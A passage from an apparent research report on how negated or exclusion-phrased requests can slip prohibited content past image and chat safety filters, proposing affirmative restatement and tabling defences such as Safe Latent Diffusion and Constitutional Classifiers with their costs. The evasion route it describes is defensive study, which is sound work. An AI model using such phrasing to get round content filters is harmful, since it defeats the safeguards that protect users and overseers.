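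The same step could prevent some false alarms. A word filter might block "a busy restaurant with no empty tables", but the restatement "a busy restaurant with every table occupied" describes a permitted picture. This works only if the operator lets the restatement override the word filter, which is risky if the restatement is wrong.

Restating requests to help a filter recognise what would remain after an exclusion is plausible but has not been tested directly. Hwang and colleagues rewrote prompts for a different purpose, to help a generator leave an object out. The model that restates requests must also handle negation correctly. If it correctly restates 90% of prohibited exclusions and the filter catches 95% of those, the two steps together catch 85.5%, assuming that the filter misses all the incorrectly restated requests. That would be a large improvement for a filter that currently misses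 most exclusions, but a small one for a filter that already understands them.

Questions to a chat assistant need a different kind of restatement, in which the model should describe the answer it would give. For "What should I avoid if I want my table to look full?", the description could be "a short list of things that make a table look bare". Rewording the question as "How do I empty a table?" would make the filter block a legitimate question. For a contrastive instruction, the model could describe each half separately, so that the acceptable half does not hide the other.

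A fair test would compare the original requests with affirmative restatements and with paraphrases that keep the exclusion. The paraphrases would show whether any benefit came from removing the negation or from clearer wording. The test should also include harmless exclusions, because a restatement that exaggerates what the user wants would increase over-refusal.

### Defences compared

Researchers have tested several ways to make generators follow exclusions, but only with harmless content. Defences that block prohibited output were tested on harmful requests, but their developers did not report results for exclusions.

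| Defence | Route to prohibited output | Tested on exclusion requests? | Reported or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder repairs, such as NegationCLIP and DeRO | The generator ignores a negation | Yes, with harmless content | Extra training or extra prompts; harmful exclusions may also work better |
| Naming a substitute object in the prompt | The generator ignores a negation | Yes, with harmless objects | Changes the picture the user requested |
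| Language-model judge that reads every input field | The generator correctly follows a harmful exclusion | No, only on other requests | About 1.5 seconds per check for GPT-4o with detailed instructions; some false alarms |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Any request that leads towards a listed concept | No, only on other requests | One more prediction per step; changes some pictures |
| VL-DNP | Any request that leads to visible prohibited content | No, only on other requests | 29.7 seconds per image instead of 8.0 |
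| Layered checks with a filter on the finished image | Any request, if the harm is visible or the request reveals it | No separate results | Several checks per image; wasted computing when the final check blocks a picture |
| Safe-completion training | Elimination phrasing and contrastive instructions | No, only on benign, dual-use and malicious requests in general | Additional training; less detail in some legitimate answers |
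| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Harmful answers about the weapons they cover | No, only on other requests | 23.7% more computing; refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | The same, including answers that look harmless without the question | No, only on other requests | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of traffic refused |
| Step-by-step reasoning in a guard | Requests whose result the guard has to work out | No; no gain on standard moderation tests | About 100 times LeanGuard's computing |
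| Affirmative restatement before filtering | Exclusions that an input filter misses | Untested as a safeguard | One more model call per restated request; possible over-refusal |
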